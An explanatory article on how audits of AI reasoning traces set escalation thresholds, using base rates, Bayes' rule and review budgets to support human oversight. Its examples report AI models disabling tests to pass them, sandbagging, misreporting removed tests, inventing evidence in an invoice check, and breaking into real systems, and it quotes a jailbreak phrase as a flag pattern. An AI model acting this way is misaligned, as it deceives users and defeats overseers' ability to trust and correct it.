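# Escalation thresholds and human review budgets in automated audits of AI reasoning

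## What is an automated reasoning audit, and why does it need a review budget?

An automated reasoning audit uses AI models to check the text that other AI models write while they work towards an answer or an action. This text is usually called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The auditing models score each trace against written principles, such as "do not invent evidence", and pass the most suspect cases to a small number of human reviewers. A trace contains a violation if a careful, fully informed human reviewer would judge that it breaks a principle. Real reviewers fall short of that ideal, but the definition needs a fixed standard.

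OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early public demonstration, in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model, read the reasoning of a newer model during its training on coding tasks. The newer model had to make a set of software tests pass, and it sometimes did so by switching the tests off, often after the plan had appeared in its reasoning. GPT-4o caught far more of this when it could see the reasoning as well as the actions. By December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described it as typical for one advanced model to review another's actions and reasoning text, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AI companies, outside organisations and governments all use such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

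Reading a model's reasoning helps detect some kinds of misbehaviour more than others. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts with human labels, mainly covers reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms. Access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because cheating leaves evidence in the code anyway.

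### One trace through the pipeline

Suppose a company asks a model to check whether 40 invoices match a bank statement. In its reasoning, the model concludes that 31 match and that the scans of the other nine are unreadable. It then decides to report that all 40 match because the user wants a simple answer. The user sees only "All 40 invoices match" and has no reason to doubt it, even though the model invented evidence for nine invoices.

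This case is made up, but similar ones have happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that removed a failing test, mentioned the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that the integration tests had been converted.

Next the AI grader, a separate model, reads the invoice trace alongside the principles and scores how likely it is that the trace contains a violation. The grader needs more detailed instructions than "Do not invent evidence". Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce wrote a rubric for each behaviour, with a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples and a format for the verdict. The grader then marked each session for whether the behaviour was present, whether the case was a "tough call" and whether it was severe. The team developed the rubrics over several rounds. According to *Measuring coding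 agent misalignment in the wild*, it ran them on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and rewrote the rubrics accordingly.

Suppose the invoice trace scores 3.1, on a scale where an ordinary clean trace scores around 0. Whoever runs the audit has set an escalation threshold, the score at or above which a trace goes to a human. The pipeline flags the invoice trace because 3.1 is above that threshold. A reviewer compares the reasoning with the final answer, finds the nine unreadable scans and confirms the flag. If the scans had been legible and the matches real, the reviewer would have dismissed the flag.

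*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an arrangement at AI companies in which monitors flag transcripts after the event, and people judge whether the activity is concerning and decide what to do about it. By then the company may already have acted on the AI's answer. Monitoring can also trigger automatic safeguards, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes.

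Working pipelines have more stages than this one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes on the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Extra layers save human time but can lose cases. GovAI points out that a later filter may discard a transcript that an earlier one flagged. A single grader with one threshold is enough to show how the trade-offs work.

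### Why people cannot read everything

If a company's models produce 100,000 traces a week and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, reading them all would take 25,000 hours a week, or 625 people working full time. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2025 that having humans monitor agents' actions by hand "almost certainly won't scale", and the volumes have grown since.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures that Anthropic has published about its internal agents. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read about one transcript in a million, or fewer. With so few reviewed, the audit depends mostly on how transcripts are selected for review.

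Fifteen minutes is also optimistic for long traces. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the planned two days on site became six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, the fees for running the models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A case like that would use up a week's budget of fifteen-minute reviews by itself.

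Some designers tell the grader in its instructions that human reviewers can't check everything. One prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, includes the line "Human attention is limited, so flagging every conversation is not an option."

### Why the graders need checking

If people cannot read the traces, they may have to rely on the graders' conclusions. The Hugging Face investigators had to do this a good deal, and they warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. One of the problems that Hall and Thompson quote from METR's account is especially troublesome for an audit of reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If the invoice trace had said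 "the other nine follow the same pattern, so they match too", a grader with this habit might well have accepted this reasoning.

A weak grader can also make a model look better than it is. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had AI judges assess whether reasoning steps supported their conclusion, without showing them the right answer. Weaker judges missed sycophancy (giving way to what the user seems to want) that stronger judges caught. Auditors therefore can't tell whether a low violation count reflects sound reasoning or a weak grader until someone has tested the grader.

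That measurement needs cases whose true status is known, and METR built its collection to provide them. Reviewers checked 2,690 transcripts by hand. When the graders were set to wrongly flag 5% of the clean transcripts, the best caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models at the same 5% rate, and the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models refused to grade the logs. These results are good but probably overstate the graders' ability, because METR produced many of its examples by instructing models to misbehave, and such cases are often obvious. METR concluded that graders like these are useful if there is capacity to review some false positives by hand.

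An auditor can also use fixed rules instead of an AI grader, if the model writes its reasoning in a form the rules can check. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to write its reasoning as named steps with listed inputs and outputs, in a notation resembling the Python programming language. In one task the model applied a list of medical scoring rules to a patient's notes, and a short query could test whether every rule had its own evaluation step. The 14% of traces that failed this test led to the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 47% for those that passed. Other checks were less informative. In a second task, based on formulas, 49% of traces failed an arithmetic check, but their answers were as accurate as the rest. Fixed rules are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but most of them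 inspect only the form of the reasoning, so a well-formed step reading "invoice 32: match" would pass even if invoice 32 were unreadable.

### Four outcomes and two jobs

Every trace in the audit ends in one of four ways.

| | Trace contains a violation | Trace is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Not flagged** | Miss | Correct pass |

The invoice trace was a hit, but with blander wording it might have scored below the threshold and become a miss. A model could cause a false alarm by writing "I could say that all 40 match, but nine are unreadable, so I will report 31". That trace is honest, but it contains the words a grader looks for.

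Four measures follow from these counts:

- The catch rate is the share of violations that the audit flags: hits ÷ (hits + misses). Other names for it are recall and true-positive rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean traces that the audit flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes).
- Precision is the share of flagged traces that contain a violation: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).
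- Residual risk is the share of unreviewed traces that contain a violation. If people review every flagged trace and nothing else, it equals misses ÷ (misses + correct passes).

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both count false alarms. The false-positive rate divides false alarms by all clean traces and describes the grader. Precision also depends on how common violations are in the traffic, so it can be poor when violations are rare, even if the false-positive rate is tiny. Residual risk refers to all unreviewed traces, not just unflagged ones, because a pipeline can flag more traces than people have time to open, as Anthropic's does by a factor of about 2,000.

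Reviewing flagged traces catches individual violations, so someone can correct the invoice report or look into the model that wrote it. It also shows the auditor the precision, since each review ends in a hit or a false alarm. It cannot show the catch rate or the number of misses, because the misses are among the traces that nobody opened. An auditor could confirm 60 violations in a week without knowing whether 5 or 500 others were missed.

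Estimating how many cases the grader misses therefore requires evidence that does not depend on its flags. AISI estimated how often a cheating monitor missed cases by testing it on examples that people had found by hand, but still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This method is limited by how the examples were found. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. A more direct method is to have people review an audit sample, a set of traces picked at random regardless of their score.

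Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the other. Hall and Thompson judged the graders they tested unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is on average. The same people review traces for both jobs, so every quarter of an hour they spend on a random trace, which is almost certainly clean, is time they can't spend on a suspicious one. The second job provides assurance, which is a statement about undetected violations that the evidence supports at a stated level of confidence, such as "we are 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand unreviewed traces contains a violation". How much assurance a fixed amount of human review can provide has to be calculated.

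### The running example

An imaginary company's models write 100,000 reasoning traces a week. Of these, 100 contain a violation, so the base rate (the share of traces with a violation) is 0.1%. The review budget is 500 traces a week. At 15 minutes each, they take 125 hours to review, a little more than three full-time jobs.

Neither figure is unrealistic. In the public collection of coding sessions that Zhang studied, 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling, meaning that the agent made its work look more complete or certain than it was. In Transluce's own traffic, the figure was 0.1%. The 500 reviews cover one trace in 200, a far larger share than Anthropic's one in a million. Even so, without a grader to help select the traces, reviewers who picked 500 at random would find a violation only about once every two weeks.

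The imaginary grader gives every trace a score. Scores for clean traces follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0, and scores for violations follow one centred on 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of clean traces score between −1 and 1, and about two-thirds of violations score between 2 and 4. The curves overlap, so no threshold can separate the two groups perfectly. The grader is still strong, because a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean trace about 98% of the time. The best graders in METR's 2025 tests scored 96% on this measure for reward hacking and 91% for sandbagging.

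This example is idealised. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the gap between METR's two figures shows that some violations are harder to spot than others. The example also assumes that the model does nothing to lower its own scores. Trusted monitoring, in which a weaker but trusted model scores a stronger one's work, does not rely on that assumption. Finally, the example stipulates that the company has 100 violations a week. That is the number a real auditor most wants to know, but a real company would have only the scores and whatever its reviewers found.

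## Why are most flags false when violations are rare?

In the running example, most of a grader's flags would be false even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of clean traces. The company's models write 99,900 clean traces a week, so a 1% false-positive rate produces 999 false alarms. A threshold of about 2.33 gives that rate, and 75 of the 100 violations score above it. Reviewers therefore receive 1,074 flags, of which 75 are real, for a precision of 7%. The queue is more than twice the review budget of 500.

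Most flags are false even though the grader is working properly. It correctly classifies 99% of clean traces and 75% of violations, but there are 999 clean traces for every violation, so the 1% of clean traces it wrongly flags outnumber the violations it catches. Expecting most flags to be real because the grader is "99% accurate" is the base-rate fallacy.

As a formula:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

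With the figures above, that is 0.00075 ÷ (0.00075 + 0.00999), or 7%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easier in odds, which compare the number of violations with the number of clean traces. Before any grading, the odds that a trace contains a violation are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

odds after a flag = odds before × (catch rate ÷ false-positive rate)

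Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.75 ÷ 0.01 = 75, so a flag raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to 75:999. That is one violation for about every 13 false alarms, so about 7% of flags are correct, as before.

If 1 in 1,000 cases is a violation, the likelihood ratio (the catch rate divided by the false-positive rate) would have to be 999 for half the flags to be real. With a false-positive rate of 1%, raising the catch rate from 75% to 100% would bring the ratio to only 100 and precision to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 75% of violations would bring the ratio to 750 and precision to 43%. Reducing false positives can raise the ratio much further because the catch rate cannot exceed 100%.

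*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether a paper's references are real, reaches the same conclusion. If 2% of references were fabricated, only 4% of the references GPT-5.1 flagged would be fabricated. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 2, meaning GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a real one. A more conservative model caught fewer fabrications but had better precision because its false-positive rate was much lower.

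Bayes' rule also applies to a single score. The invoice trace scored 3.1, and on the example's two bell curves that score is about 120 times as likely for a violation as for a clean trace. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 120 gives roughly 1 to 8, or an 11% chance that the trace contains a violation, before anyone opens it. The same score would mean a 55% chance if violations made up 1% of the traffic, and a 1.2% chance if they made up 0.01%. Reviewers therefore need to know the base rate to convert a score into a probability.

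### What 500 reviews catch at three base rates

Suppose the company sets its threshold so that the grader flags exactly as many traces as people can review, and that the reviewers judge every one correctly. The table gives the average weekly result for 100,000 traces.

| Base rate | Violations | Caught with 500 reviews | Clean traces among the 500 | Precision | Caught with 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
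| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 428 | 72 | 86% | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 65 | 435 | 13% | 74 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 6.6 | 493 | 1.3% | 7.5 |

Real estimates span this range. In the system card for GPT-5 (the safety report that accompanied the model), OpenAI reported that a monitor reading the reasoning had flagged deception, some of it minor, in 2.1% of responses. This raw flag rate includes the monitor's errors. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on recent internal coding work, the rate of misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level was 1 in 10,000.

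When the violation rate is 1 in 100, the company has too few reviewers. Most of their reviews find a violation, and even with a perfect grader they could find only 500 of the 1,000 violations. That is 72 more than they catch now, while doubling the number of reviews would add 200.

When 1 in 10,000 traces contains a violation, the company has enough reviewers, but its grader is too imprecise. A perfect grader would let reviewers find all ten violations in ten reviews, but with the actual grader they spend 493 of their 500 reviews on clean traces. Another 500 reviews, or 125 hours of work, would find about one more violation. Improving the grader would help much more. If violations scored 4 on average instead of 3, reviewers could find the same six or seven in about 24 reviews.

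*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this kind of limited review on agents that reported success at tasks they had failed, much like the model in the invoice example. A simple text classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. These contained 72% of the false successes (95% confidence interval 63% to 80%), and half of the flags were right. The figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If only 1 in 1,000 had been, about 1.3% of the same classifier's flags would have been right at the same threshold. The choice of grader also mattered, since the 10% of runs picked by the strongest AI judge contained only 13% of the false successes.

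Anthropic faced a far more extreme case in 2026, when it searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like those in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. People would have needed 2.3 million hours to read them at 15 minutes each, so Claude did the second stage. The search found four incidents, involving seven runs in all. Fewer than one in a million of the first scan's flags led to the discovery of an incident.

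### Why test sets overstate precision

Because violations are rare, evaluators build test sets with a much higher proportion of them than real traffic has. A representative sample of 1,000 traces from the running example would contain about one violation, too few to estimate a catch rate. Even OpenAI had only 21 real internal transcripts labelled at the second-highest severity to test its coding monitor on.

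A test set enriched with violations can still measure the catch rate and the false-positive rate, since each is calculated from only one kind of trace, but precision changes with the mix. On a test set of 500 violations and 500 clean traces, the running example's grader would flag 375 of the violations and five of the clean traces. Its precision would be 99%, compared with 7% on the company's traffic.

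In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal runs, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested their own detectors, one of which caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of clean runs. On the test data, about half of which were attacks, those rates give a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 80%. Precision falls to 7.6% when 2% of runs are attacks, and to 0.4% when 0.1% are.

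To convert a published result, a reader can take the catch rate and false-positive rate and put them into the formula with a realistic base rate. If a paper gives only the precision and the mix of the test set, the odds form still works:

1. Turn the precision into odds. A precision of 80% is 4 to 1.
2. Divide by the odds of a violation in the test set. For a half-and-half set these are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4.
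3. Multiply by the realistic odds. At 1 in 1,000 the result is 4 to 999, or 0.4%.

Some benchmarks now report precision at the base rate expected in real use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models spot malicious requests, estimates that rate at 8%. None of the models it evaluated had both high enough precision and few enough misses.

The conversion assumes that clean cases in the test resemble clean cases in real traffic, and they often don't. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary clean runs but 39% of "hard negatives", clean runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. An AI monitor running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied even more. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean runs in one benchmark and 31% in another, so at the same attack rate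 its precision would be 32% with the first figure and 5% with the second. An auditor therefore needs a false-positive rate measured on the company's own traffic.

The GPT-5 monitor illustrates both problems. OpenAI estimated its precision at 81% and its catch rate at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but the system card doesn't give the proportion of each. If half the conversations were deceptive, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Yet it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in a sample meant to represent real use. Either deceptive conversations made up much less than half of the dataset, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than normal ones. Either way, the 81% precision may not hold in real use.

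### Establishing a false-positive rate of 0.1%

An auditor needs many clean traces to establish that a grader's false-positive rate is low. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance that the grader would flag none of *n* clean traces would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% once *n* reaches 2,995. So about 3,000 clean traces with no false alarms support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If there is one false alarm, the auditor needs about 4,700.

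A grader whose true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1% would usually fail this test, because it would flag three of the 3,000 traces on average. Estimating the rate takes more data. If a grader raises ten false alarms in 10,000 clean traces, its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The grader in the running example catches 46 violations a week when its threshold is set for a 0.1% rate, so its precision would be between 20% and 49% across that range. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take nearly 100,000 traces, roughly a week's output.

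One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 clean runs. This shows only that its false-positive rate is unlikely to exceed 0.4%. If 1 run in 1,000 contained a violation, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would still make five out of six flags false. The perfect result was also due in large part to the benchmark, in which each type of run came from its own template. On a second benchmark, the same detector did no better than chance.

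Having people confirm that 3,000 traces are clean would take six weeks of the review budget. Ordinary traffic is almost all clean, so the auditor can run the grader on that instead and have people review only the traces it flags. Even without human review, the share of traffic that the grader flags limits its false-positive rate. If it flags 1.07% of all traces, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1.07% of the clean ones.

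### Precision in two human-checked studies

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English chatbot conversations for users mistreating the assistant. They used the dataset's existing labels from an AI moderation classifier and their own lists of word patterns. The lists are much cruder than AI graders, but the same base-rate arithmetic applies to both. One list matched profanity. An author read 55 of the messages it flagged and found that nine were abuse aimed at the assistant, a precision of 16.4% (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 28.3%). Swearing in quoted text or fiction did not count. Another list matched apologies by the assistant, which the team wanted to compare with users' hostility. Of 18 flagged replies, 16 were real apologies, a precision of 88.9% (67.2% to 96.9%).

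The profanity list was probably no more prone to false alarms than the apology list. The main difference is that abusive swearing was much rarer than apologies. The profanity list flagged 0.79% of users' messages, and if 84% of those flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of messages. The apology list flagged about 8% of the assistant's replies, and a similar calculation gives a false-positive rate of around 1%, though this is a rough estimate based on 18 checked replies.

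Most flags can be correct even when the target is rare. A third list, of phrases used in jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), flagged only 0.43% of messages, but an AI judge considered 61 of 74 sampled flags (82%) genuine. People seldom write "ignore all previous instructions" innocently, so this list's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. All these samples may contain less information than their size suggests, because 37% of the messages flagged for mistreatment were exact copies of earlier ones.

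The second study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), used a model called WildGuard to judge whether small language models had refused jailbreak prompts or complied with them. Two authors then labelled samples by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. In an audit of 383 responses to adversarial prompts, the judge caught 97.7% of the cases where a model had complied (95.6% to 99.4%). But its precision, the share of responses marked as compliant that really were, was only 52.8% (43.6% to 61.5%). Two other rounds of labelling gave similar results. In one, which covered 1,200 responses to a wider range of prompts, precision was 58% and 60% on the two adversarial sets, and the catch rate was at least 90% for each of the twelve main models. In the other, with 1,148 usable responses, precision was 61% and the catch rate was 97%.

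Rarity can't explain these figures, since human labels put compliance at 30% of responses in the 383-response audit. The judge had a high false-positive rate, wrongly marking about 37% of the other responses as compliance. This problem is hard to see from its accuracy across all the prompts in the 1,200-response audit, which was 88%. The judge's likelihood ratio was below 3, meaning it was less than three times as likely to flag a real case as any other response. That is tolerable when the target makes up 30% of cases. If the same judge were looking for something that occurred once in 1,000 responses, reviewers would have to open about 380 flags to find one real case.

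## How is the escalation threshold set?

An auditor can set the escalation threshold from the costs of reviewing traces and missing violations, from the highest false-positive rate the organisation will accept, or from the number of traces people have time to read. In the running example, these rules give the same grader very different thresholds:

| Rule | What the auditor fixes | Threshold score | Traces flagged each week | Violations among them |
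|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $25 per review, $10,000 per violation, 80% recognition | 1.88 | 3,090 | 87 |
| Error rate | False-positive rate of 0.1% | 3.09 | 146 | 46 |
| Capacity | 500 reviews | 2.62 | 500 | 65 |

The invoice trace scored 3.1, so it would go to a reviewer under any of these rules, though it only just passes the error-rate threshold.

### The cost rule

A review is worth paying for if the loss it is likely to avert exceeds its cost. The auditor should therefore escalate a trace when:

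probability of a violation > review cost ÷ (loss averted × chance that the reviewer recognises the violation)

Suppose a review costs $25, catching a violation averts a loss of $10,000, and reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they see. The threshold is then $25 ÷ (0.8 × $10,000), or 0.31%. About 3,090 traces a week exceed it. The invoice trace has an 11% chance of containing a violation, so a $25 review of it averts an expected loss of about $870. At the threshold, reviewers would open about 320 traces for every violation, and the reviews would still pay for themselves.

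DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of this rule for an AI model that must either act on its own answer or ask a human. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that minimises expected cost is the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake, and the model should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds that threshold. Their version leaves out the recognition term because it assumes the human gets the answer right.

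They also prove that a consistent bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and a threshold as low as 0.31% leaves very little room for bias. If the example's grader overstated every probability by one percentage point, the company would escalate all 100,000 traces. If it understated them by the same amount, the company would escalate only about 980.

Models' own estimates are much less accurate than this. DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it chose to escalate. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. On average, they behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. These models were judging their own predictions, which is different from grading another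 model's reasoning. Still, an auditor using the cost rule should work out what each score means from human-reviewed traces, rather than rely on the grader's stated probability.

Reviewers' mistakes can also raise the threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, assumes that a fixed share of cases will be wrong after review, including cases where the reviewer introduced the error. Review is then worthwhile only if the initial chance of an error exceeds that share plus the ratio of the review cost to the loss. If 1% of reviewed cases ended up wrong, reviewing a case with a 0.5% chance of error would never be worthwhile. The running example assumes that reviewers never wrongly condemn clean traces. If they sometimes do, the auditor also has to count that harm, which could be large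 when nearly every reviewed trace is clean.

### The error-rate rule

An auditor who doesn't know the base rate, or can't quantify the harm of a violation, can instead fix the false-positive rate and catch as many violations as possible within it. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the best test flags a case when its likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off. In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a score threshold is optimal.

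Setting this threshold requires only the scores of clean traces. The rule suits automatic blocking, where each false alarm interrupts someone's work, and it allows fair comparisons between graders. But it doesn't depend on how many flags people can review. A 0.1% false-positive rate would use less than a third of the company's review budget, while a 1% rate would far exceed it.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets escalation thresholds with the same arithmetic used to check a false-positive rate. Limiting that rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent clean cases, and with only 59 the threshold must be the highest score among them. One of Gao's benchmarks had 23 clean cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms on it. Gao counted this as a failure to set a threshold, not as a perfect false-positive rate.

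The 500-review threshold in the running example corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.44%. Certifying that rate would take about 690 clean traces. With only that many traces, the threshold would typically be about 3.1, and the grader would catch about 46 violations instead of 65. Ordinary traffic can supply a larger set, which would allow a lower threshold.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that review capacity usually determines the false-positive rate. When violations are rare, nearly all flags are false, so limiting the false-positive rate is almost the same as limiting the number of flags.

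### The capacity rule and the value of another review

Under the capacity rule, reviewers start with the highest-scoring trace and work down until the budget runs out. The auditor doesn't need a loss figure, a base rate or accurate probabilities, because only the order of the scores matters. The rule is therefore the natural choice when a fixed team has more flags than it can read.

Some traces take much longer to review than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* allows for this by expressing the budget in hours. An auditor with an hourly budget should rank traces by the loss that each hour of review is likely to avert, so to rank as high as a trace that takes 15 minutes, one that takes two hours has to be eight times as likely to contain a violation.

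*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also chooses thresholds under a fixed review budget, but it adds an upper threshold above which the system accepts the machine's verdict without review. People review only the uncertain cases between the two thresholds. In the running example, this would save reviewers almost no work, because a trace would have to score about 5.3 to be 99% likely to contain a violation, and only about one violation a week scores that high.

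With 500 reviews, the last trace that reviewers open has a 2.8% chance of containing a violation, nine times the break-even probability of 0.31%. One more review would avert an average of about $226 (2.8% × 80% × $10,000, before rounding) and cost $25. Economists call the gain from relaxing a limit by one unit a shadow price. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) derives the shadow price for an academic journal, where it measures how much more impact the journal could achieve with slightly more capacity.

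The shadow price also connects the capacity rule to the cost rule. If a review cost $226 instead of $25, the cost rule would select the same 500 traces as the capacity rule. When reviewers are scarce, the cost of a review includes the value of what else they could have done with the time. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of people checking AI drafts, where the level of risk that justifies a check rises with the delay the check causes to other work. Similarly, each review that the company sets aside for a random sample gives up about $226 of averted losses.

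The benefit of each extra review shrinks as reviewers move down the list, and falls to $25, the cost of a review, at about 3,090 reviews a week. Expanding from 500 reviews to 3,090 would cost about $65,000 a week and avert about $177,000 in losses. That assumes reviewers stay as accurate with six times the work, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that thresholds should allow for people becoming less reliable as escalations increase. If reviewers recognised only 60% of the violations they reviewed, rather than 80%, they would recognise 52 of the 87 violations in the 3,090 reviews. They already recognise 52 of the 65 in the current 500, so the extra $65,000 a week would not increase the number recognised.

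The loss figure is even less certain. If catching a violation averted $1,000, the next review would avert about $23, slightly less than it cost, and the company should review about 460 traces a week. If it averted $100,000, the company should review about 13,400. A company could easily be unsure of the loss by a factor of 100, especially because review often happens after the damage is done. The number of reviews the cost rule recommends can therefore look precise but depend almost entirely on a guess about the loss.

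It is easier to calculate how large the average loss from a violation must be for another review to pay for itself than to estimate the actual loss. At 500 reviews, this break-even loss is about $1,100. Managers may be confident that the average violation costs more than that even if they don't know whether it costs $5,000 or $50,000.

If all violations cause about the same loss, the auditor doesn't need to know its size to choose which 500 traces to review. If losses differ, the auditor should rank traces by probability multiplied by loss. A trace with a 1% chance of a $100,000 violation should then come before one with a 5% chance of a $10,000 violation, even though the first trace has a lower score.

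### Why a good overall ranking can fail at a small budget

People often compare graders by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a random violation outscores a random clean trace. In the running example, it is about 98%. AUROC can be a poor guide when people can review only a small share of traces.

A grader could put 1,000 clean traces at the top of its list, followed by all 100 violations and then the other 98,900 clean traces. Each violation would outrank 99% of the clean traces, so the AUROC would be 99%, better than the running example's grader, but all 500 reviews would go to clean traces.

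Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the exact relationship. If the reviewers work down the list, then:

average catch rate over all budgets = base rate ÷ 2 + (1 − base rate) × AUROC

"All budgets" means every possible share of traces reviewed, from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Because the base rate in the running example is tiny, the average catch rate is almost the same as the AUROC, about 98%. But the catch rate with 500 reviews is only 65%. The average mostly reflects review volumes the company could never manage, such as 40,000 or 80,000 traces a week.

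They also derive an identity that links the catch rate at one budget to residual risk:

residual risk = base rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − share of traces reviewed)

In the running example, the residual risk is 0.1% × 0.353 ÷ 0.995, or 0.035%, so about one unreviewed trace in 2,800 contains a violation. Once the auditor knows the base rate and the budget, the catch rate and the residual risk determine each other, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The same improvement in the catch rate reduces residual risk much more when violations are common, so two graders' residual risks can be compared fairly only on the same traffic.

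Gulati and Wunder tested how much the choice of score matters when the review budget is small. Three open models answered problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), and then judged their own answers. One score was the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes, this is correct". The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity during judging. Gulati and Wunder then used each score to select the 5% of answers that looked most likely to be wrong.

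| Model and dataset | Answers that were wrong | AUROC: judge | AUROC: probe | Errors caught at 5% review: judge | Errors caught at 5% review: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% |
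| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% |

The probe caught more errors in every case, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The Qwen result on GSM8K shows why AUROC can mislead. The judge's AUROC was slightly higher, a difference that could easily have been chance, yet the probe caught 40% of the errors and the judge caught 31%. The gains on MATH were small because the review budget limited how many errors any method could catch. When 49% of answers are wrong, reviewing 5% of the answers can catch at most about 10% of the errors, and the probe reached that limit.

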